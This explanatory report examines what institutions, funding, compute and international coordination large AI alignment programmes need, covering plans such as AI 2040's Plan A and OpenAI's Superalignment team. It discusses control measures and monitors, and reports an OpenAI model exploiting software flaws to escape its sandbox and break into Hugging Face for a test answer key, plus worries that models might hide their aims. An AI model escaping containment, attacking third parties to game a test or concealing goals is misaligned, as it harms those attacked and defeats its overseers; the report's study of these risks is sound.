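# Institutional preconditions for large-scale AI alignment programmes

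## What is a large alignment programme, and what would it need in place first?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. That last condition is the hard part because people can correct a weak system by rejecting its bad output, but they cannot do that dependably with work they no longer understand. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives much the same reason for spending public money on the problem: methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable and autonomous ones.

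Researchers have mostly worked on alignment in small groups or inside AI companies. Some of them, and some policy writers, now want much larger programmes with hundreds of millions or billions in funding. In some versions, competitors would also promise to hold back while the work goes on.

Those competitors are the frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Few others can afford to join them, because training takes enormous computing power. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that the largest training run of 2023 used about ten billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. As a result, many people who want to study the safety of these systems do not work for the firms that own them.

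An alignment programme is an organised effort with a shared goal, a budget and a leadership. Much of the research outside the companies has instead developed as a field of separate grants. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for example, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute chose 60 to share a £27 million fund. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that contributes to the fund, gives the maximum for a single grant as $1.3 million plus computing time. One grant supports LawZero, a non-profit that is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT have a grant to apply the theory of incentives to AI systems, and two Stanford researchers have one to make the results of training more predictable. Each team works to its own plan and would carry on with it even if another team's method turned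 out far better than expected.

A programme has someone who can change everyone's plan at once. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the programmes of ARIA, a British research agency, as attempts to unlock a particular capability that would probably not arrive without the agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the leaders of the programme of that name used their authority to drop planned work and concentrate on mathematical proofs about software, with cybersecurity as the main application.

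Size is a poor way to tell programmes and fields apart, because a field such as AI safety can spend more than a programme and still have no one who decides what it should do next. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of donors, counts 184 grants in 2025 from the main AI fund of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. It also shows that the running total of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, at the small end, makes 100 to 200 grants a year, some as low as $5,000.

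### How large is large?

Four efforts mark out the range:

- Safeguarded AI, a national research programme: £59 million from ARIA.
- Resolution, a non-profit alignment institute that opened in June 2026: $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.
- The "CERN for AI", a proposed European laboratory with the particle physics centre near Geneva as its model: €30–35 billion over three years, by the estimate of Juijn and colleagues.
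- The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs: about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or roughly $35 billion today.

The Manhattan figure is rounded. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* cites an estimate of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* puts the index at 18.0 in 1945 and 321.9 in 2025, an almost eighteenfold rise in prices. In 2025 dollars, $1.89 billion is therefore about $34 billion, and $2 billion is about $36 billion. Other price indices give somewhat different results.

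Adjusting for inflation also understates the effort. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. The same share of today's American economy, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion in a single year. The project eventually cost fifteen times its original estimate, which was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944.

How the Manhattan Project's money was spent matters more for alignment than the total. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) found that about 80 per cent went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Los Alamos cost $74 million, or about $1.3 billion in 2025 prices. That is around eight times Resolution's grant, while the whole project cost more than two hundred times as much as the grant. The European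 proposal also puts infrastructure first, basing its €30–35 billion on what it would take to secure competitive computing capacity. The right order of magnitude for an alignment programme therefore depends on a technical judgement about whether it has to train its own frontier models. If the work is mainly theory and experiments on existing models, Los Alamos is the better comparison. A programme that has to train frontier models will also need to fund the computing infrastructure.

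### What a programme may need

Eight resources come up repeatedly in these plans: money, computing power, skilled people, time, access to frontier models, security, public legitimacy and the authority to stop work. Few programmes would need all eight in full, and some are much easier to acquire than others.

Money is currently one of the easier preconditions to meet. Resolution went from a first conversation with Coefficient Giving to a confirmed grant in six weeks, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling the grant its largest for technical AI safety so far. The European laboratory would need more than a single philanthropist could provide, and International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* looks mainly to the EU, its member countries and private partners for funding.

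How much computing power a programme needs depends on its design. Juijn and colleagues want a laboratory that can build frontier models. They counted about 32,000 specialised AI chips across Europe's eight public supercomputers, at a time when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Resolution plans to use computing power for small and medium-sized experiments and for AI models that do part of the reasoning, but not for large training runs.

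The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that plenty of people have a project to propose, but few seem able to build an organisation around one, and a larger budget would not quickly change that. Resolution names the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the bottlenecks to spending money well. It hopes to employ between 40 and 80 staff within two years, and concedes that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse.

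A programme's access to models depends partly on its security. Developers now keep some of their most capable models from general release for long periods, and Resolution expects them to demand serious security before sharing such models with outsiders. Sometimes a developer may be unable to share a model at all, because other parties also help decide who gets access. An independent programme could therefore have enough money and staff but still be limited to studying older models. Security is also needed to contain dangerous experiments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for government data centres with no connection to outside networks, where researchers could test the riskiest models.

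Time is different, because some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however large the budget. How much time a programme has depends largely on people outside it. A programme that aims to make a certain kind of system safe before anyone builds one has only until the fastest developer builds it.

Authority to stop work is the power to halt a training run or a release when the evidence looks bad. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed creating this authority by sorting work into three tiers of risk. Companies could do low-risk work freely. For medium-risk work, they would have to disclose their plans confidentially and accept outside audits. They could do the most dangerous training only in government-owned data centres under official oversight. Resolution has no such power and does not seek it. It has stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it can speak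 out if it finds only obstacles, but such a warning works only if someone with authority acts on it.

Public legitimacy is the easiest of the eight preconditions to forget, perhaps because the Manhattan Project managed without much of it. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work. A peacetime programme has to keep its support through budgets and elections. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, argues that capacity to evaluate AI models is worthless if governments dismantle the institutions that use it, and reports that political support for Britain's has already weakened.

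### Coordination at three levels

Time and the authority to stop both depend on what other parties do. Whether a programme can count on having either depends on coordination capacity, which is the ability of companies or governments to make a joint commitment, check that everyone keeps it, and respond when somebody breaks it. The term covers quite different arrangements inside a company, between companies and between states.

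Inside a company, coordination means that managers, product teams and safety researchers can bind one another, for instance by agreeing that no model goes on sale until it has passed certain tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier AI safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and precautions a developer intends to apply as its models become more capable. They supply only the commitment, so checking and response have to come from elsewhere, such as a board, an auditor or a law.

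AI companies already commonly coordinate by sharing the cost of research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project. OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, arguing that no single organisation can ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) is safe. This form of coordination is easy because it is cheap and obliges nobody to slow down. Joint restraint is harder because each company stands to gain by pressing on while the others wait. The Foundation for American Innovation did not expect goodwill to be enough and wanted the government to compel the leading companies to cooperate.

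States have cooperated most on assessing the evidence about AI risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) involved more than 100 experts and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative. The report gives governments a common account of the risks, but nominating a representative does not commit a government to anything about its own AI development.

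Weak commitments at one level make commitments at other levels harder to keep. Keeping a promise to delay a release until tests are satisfactory is expensive for a company if its rivals have made no such promise. A group of companies in one country faces the same problem if companies abroad have made no such promise.

### Necessary, helpful or first

A precondition is something that must hold for a programme to succeed. Some preconditions have to exist before the programme starts, while the programme itself can build others during the work. People discussing institutions and alignment often conflate three claims about an institution: that it is strictly necessary, that it raises the odds of success, and that it has to exist before the work begins.

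A single programme that succeeded without an institution would refute the claim that the institution is strictly necessary. The claim that it improves the odds of success is more modest. If, to use invented numbers, a programme would succeed one time in ten without an agreement among developers and three times in ten with one, the agreement would be well worth having but not necessary. Showing such a difference requires comparing many similar programmes, and there have been few. The claim about timing is separate from both, because an institution can be necessary or helpful without having to be in place first.

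A security regime may be strictly necessary for a programme's second year of work without having to be in place at the start. A new institute that works on theory and on publicly available models has little worth stealing, so it can hire its security staff, fit out its building and pass its inspections during the first year, provided that it finishes before it asks a developer for an unreleased model. An agreement not to race, however, may be needed from the first day. If the programme needs five years and a competitor builds the dangerous system in the second, an agreement signed in the third comes too late.

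Companies may not have to agree on safety rules first, because some plans reverse the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal, the government would set up the project, and the companies would then work out common safety rules inside it as one of its first tasks. Plans that build institutions along the way usually still depend on one that already exists. This one needs a government with the legal power and the will to compel the companies.

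Treating a merely helpful institution as a condition for starting could delay the technical work for years while people negotiate. A programme that starts without an agreement it needed first could spend billions on research that a competitor overtakes. Which institutions and agreements must exist before a large alignment programme can work, and which can people build once it is under way?

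## Why might coordination have to come before the technical work?

People who want an agreement first usually argue from time. A simple version of the argument has three premises:

1. Making AI systems safe when they are more capable than people takes a certain amount of serial time, the kind of research time that a larger budget cannot shorten.
2. Competition leaves developers less time than that.
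3. Only an agreement to wait, or a lead so large that nobody can catch up, can supply the rest.

If all three are true, a programme with ample money and excellent researchers will still fail unless somebody has secured extra time for it.

A short formula shows how much extra time that is. Let N be the years of serial research still to do at the pace of human researchers, and s the factor by which AI research assistants speed it up. L is the leading developer's lead in years, all of which it could spend on safety before a rival overtook it, and D is the delay to which the rivals agree. The programme finishes in time if

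N/s ≤ L + D

Suppose N is 10, s is 4 and L is 0.5. The research then takes two and a half years. The lead covers six months of that, so an agreement has to provide the other two years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of N or s.

The formula sets a deadline for the agreement, but researchers can start work before the agreement is reached. Anything they finish early lowers N. In the example, rivals have to start holding back within six months of when the leader could build the dangerous system.

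Some research may not speed up at all, such as a trial that has to run for a year. If one of the ten years of work can't be shortened, the work takes 1 + 9/4 = 3.25 years and the agreement has to supply 2.75 years. A lead can also shrink. If AI assistants let rivals work four times as fast too, a lead of six months at today's pace lasts about six weeks. An agreed delay is set in calendar time, so faster research does not shorten it, which makes it worth more than a lead of the same nominal length.

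### How much time does the research need?

Estimates of N are guesses, and they differ enormously. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, argues that a few months would probably be far too little, mainly because some failures stay hidden. In one test of hacking skill, an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to escape its sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. Hugging Face noticed, so OpenAI could learn from the incident. A more capable model might hide its aims until it no longer had to, leaving its developers with no failure to learn from until it was too late.

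Kokotajlo also expects repeated interruptions. AI design may change fundamentally several times on the way to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything), and each change could force developers to stop a training run and start again. Safety measures may also need extra computing, which would lengthen training. This is part of the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a system safely.

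He doubts that human researchers could finish in a decade, but he finds a few years plausible for a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. If research also sped up a hundredfold, three years would equal 300 years of serial human work. More likely, training runs, experiments and human checking would slow the research, so s would be much lower than the machines' speed of thought suggests.

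Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that it could take decades of dedicated research before anyone has good reason to believe development can safely resume. With N at 30 and the other numbers unchanged, an agreement would have to last seven years. Both estimates come from people who think the danger is severe, and no experiment would settle the matter.

Many people reject the first premise. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the AI Futures Project's latest proposal, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon. Another is that alignment is easy and markets will solve it. If either is right, the research can be finished in the time that competition already leaves, so D is zero and an agreement would impose large burdens without any benefit.

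### What different amounts of political will would buy

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has matched safety plans to the political will behind them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives most time to the plan that needs most cooperation. Dividing ten years of research by the time available gives the speed-up that AI assistants would have to deliver under each plan:

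| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety work | Speed-up needed for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | None |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 3 to 10 times |
| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2–9 months | 13 to 60 times |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Little | Higher still |
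| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Out of reach |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the lower risk under Plan A is consistent with the time argument.

Greenblatt's practical advice fits the case for putting coordination first less well. He recommends that people working on the problem concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of company staff and leaders. An agreement may do the most good if it is reached, but working towards it may still be a poor use of more effort if it is very unlikely to happen. The time argument covers only the value of the extra years, while a decision about where to work also depends on the chance of getting them.

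### Can one company wait alone?

The second premise depends on how companies behave when waiting puts them at a disadvantage, and the record from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in November when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Competition should make it hard to keep a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, but one company's change of policy cannot show that competition was the cause.

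Competition does not make all restraint impossible, since OpenAI has shown some without a treaty obliging it to. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. Fortune reported in the same month that OpenAI had paused training after AI agents escaped a sandbox.

The restraint was also brief. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. A developer that shelves a release can also keep training its next system. The time argument depends on the most dangerous work stopping for perhaps two years, and nothing OpenAI did in 2026 comes close to testing such a pause.

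Developers' beliefs about the danger also matter. A company that was certain its next model would kill its own staff would have every reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. Competition is harmful when developers are unsure of the danger but know they will lose something by delaying, which is roughly the present situation.

A company's or country's lead limits how long it can wait. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether the gap will grow or narrow. Eight months is near the top of Greenblatt's range for Plan C.

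A lead can last longer if the follower depends on the leader. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If Chinese developers slowed to half their speed when the Americans stopped, a six-month lead would last a year. For it to last two and a half years, they would have to slow to a fifth of their speed. The third premise thus leaves out the possibility that one government may be able to gain some time by itself, though probably less than the research needs.

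### The ability to stop

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguish the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. Their "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have good grounds to think that progress could resume safely. They want governments to build the Off Switch now and expect a Halt to be needed later.

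This distinction helps to sort preconditions by date. Governments that disagree about the danger could still build the means to count AI chips and inspect data centres, which would also help against terrorism and other misuse. If they wait until they agree, building these systems may take longer than the lead lasts.

Barnett and Scher compare the plan for an off switch and a halt to AI development with three alternatives. In a US national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. A light-touch approach leaves most decisions to companies, much as now. Under mutual sabotage, countries slow one another by threatening to damage rival projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low with an off switch and a halt, middling with mutual sabotage, and high with a national project or a light-touch approach. They rate the risk of war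 as low with a halt and high with a national project or mutual sabotage.

These ratings rest on their own analysis, and they list serious drawbacks to the option they favour, a halt. It would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy, because someone would still have to solve the technical problem during the halt. It could also lock in bad political conditions, a risk they rate as middling.

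MIRI turned the idea into a draft international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

Halting development at today's models also keeps the wait, N/s, long, because researchers have only those models to help them and s stays low. Letting AI improve under supervision could shorten the wait, but it means working with more dangerous systems. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, takes this approach.

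### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. (Its lettered alternatives are not Greenblatt's: Plan B, for example, involves sabotaging Chinese AI development, and Plan S is a complete shutdown.)

In the story, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election, and the next president offers China a deal. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the story's writing, explains how the deal could work between governments that each expect the other to cheat. They would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. Next, they would find existing chips through sales records and the huge electricity use of large data centres.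 The authors expect to locate 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips would go into licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors could check the other's monitoring equipment. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware cost at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent on the price of each new data centre.

The deal would ban automated AI research in which AI systems design better ones at an ever faster rate. Companies could still train models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together. Data centres used for training would publish logs of their work, including their alignment methods, while those serving customers would stay private. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that none of this creates a global central planner. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched.

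Progress would stop for a time in the mid-2030s, when AI systems had reached the level of the best human experts. The alignment work of the decade then goes through four stages:

- Developers build strong control systems, which are meant to keep AI safe even if it is hostile. Guarded data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies watch every action and pass suspicious ones to people, while teams of attackers look for gaps.
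- Researchers use better training data, redesigned training and tools for examining a model's internal workings to produce expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, although nobody can yet guarantee this in every situation.
- Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment.
- They help design AI that people can understand far more reliably, or about which they can prove things mathematically.

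If this goes well, people give AI systems a limited veto in about 2040, for instance over launching nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence begins. Otherwise, the pause continues. The schedule depends on AI systems doing most of the alignment research, and on control methods containing any that prove untrustworthy.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. In his view, a high s is of little use if the research it speeds up is wrong. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the evidence it produced might persuade governments to switch to a full shutdown.

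Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, but a president elected that November would not take office until January 2029. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to need another one or two years of development. By Kokotajlo's median, then, a deal that waited for the election would arrive late, unless somebody had already built much of that technology.

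### How long would a deal last?

Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a fifty-year pause. Arms agreements weaken over time. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them, and the last expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A hidden project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might reach a dangerous level after a little more than a decade. Better chips and methods could eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model, and inspectors would then no longer know where to look. An agreement therefore has to last long enough for the research but end before cheating becomes easy.

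Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's authors see a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A shorter delay would face less risk. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.3 per cent a year, and the agreement would have about an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years (0.52 to the power of 0.2).

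With ten years of research to do and a six-month lead, the speed-up from AI has a large effect on how long the agreement must hold:

| Speed-up s | Research time | Delay needed | Chance the deal survives that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 9.5 years | 54% |
| 2 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 75% |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 2 years | 88% |
| 10 | 1 year | 0.5 years | 97% |

Technical progress and diplomacy therefore help each other. Faster research and problems solved beforehand both reduce what diplomats have to deliver. However, a constant yearly risk of failure is a simplifying assumption. An agreement between distrustful rivals could easily be most fragile in its first two years, and it may weaken so gradually that nobody can say when it stopped working.

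If the deal collapsed, the world could also end up worse off than if nobody had signed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that computing power would keep growing while the deal held back software, increasing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the race then resumed, developers would have ten thousand times as much computing power.

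The AI Futures Project wants to make the build-up reversible. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or each could put its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Friedman objects that valuable, deliberately vulnerable buildings invite a first strike in a crisis. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. A government might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

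In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the equipment in them. The reader guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so the delay would outlast the treaty. The Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its holder much more power in a world that had given up the rest of its chips.

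### A shared danger is not yet a bargain

Friedman's main objection would stand even if the monitoring worked perfectly. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the military and how to share the gains. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the terms preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see them as a disguised attempt to contain China.

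An invented example shows why fear alone may not be enough. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100 points, to be divided between the United States and China. Both believe that racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the United States would win 80 per cent of the value if catastrophe were avoided. Racing is then worth 48 points to the United States and 12 to China. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which leaves 85 points. If the United States got 60 of those and China got 25, both would be better off than if they raced.

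No bargain is possible if their beliefs diverge enough. Suppose Washington puts the risk of racing at only 5 per cent, so that racing is worth 76 points to it. Beijing still fears a 40 per cent risk but expects to catch up and win half the value, which makes racing worth 30 points to it. Together they would need at least 106 points to accept a deal, which is more than any deal could offer.

A country may also stop wanting a bargain it once accepted. Suppose the two countries agree on the original split and Chinese companies then catch up, as the plan intends. Racing is now worth 30 points to each country, more than the 25 that China accepted. A fair split still exists, but the countries have to renegotiate while each has the power to destroy the other's data centres. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping the terms, but Friedman argues that they cannot give it a reason to keep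 wanting them.

Plan A provides few procedures for that second negotiation. *Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a scene in the scenario where the American president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other over a Chinese discovery until they agree to ban it. A working agreement would normally narrow such disputes and provide a way to settle them. Any procedure that suited one country might be unacceptable to the other, and neither would readily give a third country the deciding vote.

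The Project replied to this critique that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and that it would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone designed one. It also argued that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China catches up, the United States will become more interested as China becomes less so. This is a fair answer to the claim that no bargain can exist, but it does not address the possibility that a country misjudges its own position, or that terms suit both countries in 2030 and only one in 2035.

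Alexander's answer to the problem of sharing is that there should be plenty for everyone, because the economy in the scenario grows by around 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s. That would help if governments cared only about their own wealth. But the two governments Friedman describes also care about their power relative to each other, and growth cannot increase that for both at once.

Friedman also doubts that either state could carry out its side of the plan. The United States would have to direct private companies quickly while working through Congress and the courts. China would have to open military-linked work to outside audit. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own interests in the chip supply chain, would demand something in return for taking part. By the plan's own assessment, he says, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started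 or is behind schedule.

Estimates of the odds of adoption are low. Friedman reports that individual authors put them at 3 to 15 per cent, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo has already revised his figure, according to an interview announcement from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. He suggests crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular catastrophic capabilities and access to declared civilian data centres, with domestic laws that could survive a change of government. This approach is slow, and none of its early steps would make a developer wait for two years, but it could prepare the way for an agreement that would. Friedman and Kokotajlo disagree about the grand bargain, but both want more work on verification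 now and better domestic regulation of AI, neither of which requires China and the United States to agree first.

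## How far can technical work go without prior agreement?

A lot of alignment research can proceed without prior agreement. A mathematician can study how neural networks learn, and an engineer can design a monitor for data centres, regardless of relations between the United States and China. Some people would put this work first, partly because an agreement may never come and technical results would be worth having either way. They also argue that negotiators would struggle to write sensible limits for systems that nobody understands.

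### The argument in 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, argued in 2023 that the world had hardly tried to solve alignment. He counted perhaps 300 people working on it, against at least 100,000 in machine learning, and about seven on the OpenAI team studying how to align systems smarter than people. He argued that an effort of that size could not have built GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that alignment is hard. He saw alignment as a machine-learning problem that could be studied through experiments on existing models, and he wanted billion-dollar projects like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. His list of what was missing included talent and ambition but not a treaty.

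This is a good reason not to despair, but it is weak evidence that a large effort would succeed, let alone in time. OpenAI took the same view within months. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described the problem as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and listed Aschenbrenner as a contributor. After he left the company in 2024, his technical programme depended on a demanding political condition. He argued that the United States needed a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety.

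Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation wanted the American government to run an alignment programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which, he noted, had tried to master atomic weapons rather than slow them down. The programme would train models much larger than any company could justify commercially, and would deliberately teach some of them to misbehave. The government would see dangerous capabilities years before they reached the market. If alignment turned out to be as hard as the pessimists feared, the experiments would provide solid grounds for shutting development down.

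Hammond expected international rules to grow out of the domestic project, as the International Atomic Energy Agency eventually grew out of ideas from the Manhattan Project. That history is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 and tested its own bomb in 1949, and the agency opened only in 1957, well into the arms race. Hammond also assumed that the market would not lead companies to train the largest models. Companies have since trained models far beyond GPT-4 and keep some of them from release for long periods, so it is the developers who see dangerous capabilities early.

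Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, doubted that anyone needed a single plan. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he proposed four "plays" that would each help even if the others went badly: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company (he disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic), and better information security. Three of the four concern institutions, so he and people who want an agreement first disagree mostly about the order of steps. He suggested that a few companies could adopt a voluntary standard, others would follow to protect their reputations, and governments would later copy what already worked. The United States might then impose the rules abroad through sanctions or even cyberattacks, without any treaty.

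The first steps went roughly as Karnofsky hoped, and at least a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by 2025. He had also expected early standards to be so loose that a company could abandon one with no consequence beyond having to admit it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause commitments fits that description fairly well.

### Three programmes that did not wait

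Three alignment efforts have started since 2023 without an international agreement, and none of them required a developer to slow down.

| | Superalignment | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Independent non-profit |
| Started | July 2023 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Promised | 20% of the computing power OpenAI had then secured, over four years | Over £15 million at launch, and later a second round in summer 2026 | $160 million |
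| Received | Reportedly 1–2% of the company's computing power | £27 million, with a second round unlikely in 2026 | $108 million firm, $52 million conditional |
| Who could cut it | OpenAI's executives | British ministers and the other funders | Coefficient Giving |
| Results | Some research, including one prominent paper; closed in May 2024 | 60 projects, funded from February 2026 | Too new to judge |

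OpenAI gave Superalignment four years to solve the core technical problems. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast computing power to scale up the work on superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The company defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince researchers in both machine learning and safety.

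OpenAI was much vaguer about the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One of them recalled that nobody ever settled whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in 2026, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that the team's real share was 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on the oldest chips. That was at most a tenth of what the team was due if the promise meant 20 per cent every year, but if the bulk was due in the fourth year, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team.

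The team's budget came up for review every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Most of Kahn's sources dated the worst of the shortage from November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned. One source thought the shortage had existed from the beginning. According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

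OpenAI had made a commitment that nobody could check and no outsider could enforce. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the commitment had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. This was a promising result on a small version of the problem, but a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. When the company disbanded the team of about 25, it moved the remaining members to other work. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed the paper's lead author, Collin Burns, among the safety researchers who had left.

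Superalignment therefore provides little evidence about whether alignment is a machine-learning problem that money can solve, since OpenAI never ran the programme at the scale it had announced. It is better evidence that an alignment programme inside a company racing to build more capable AI needs a share of resources that the company's leaders cannot take back.

The Alignment Project, by contrast, has many funders and no central laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 of about 800 applications and chose 60. The average grant is about £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is roughly a fifth of the fund. No single donor could easily end the scheme, but ministers could close AISI, which runs it and is part of a government department.

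The fund has already turned out smaller than planned. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in its announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute wrote on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

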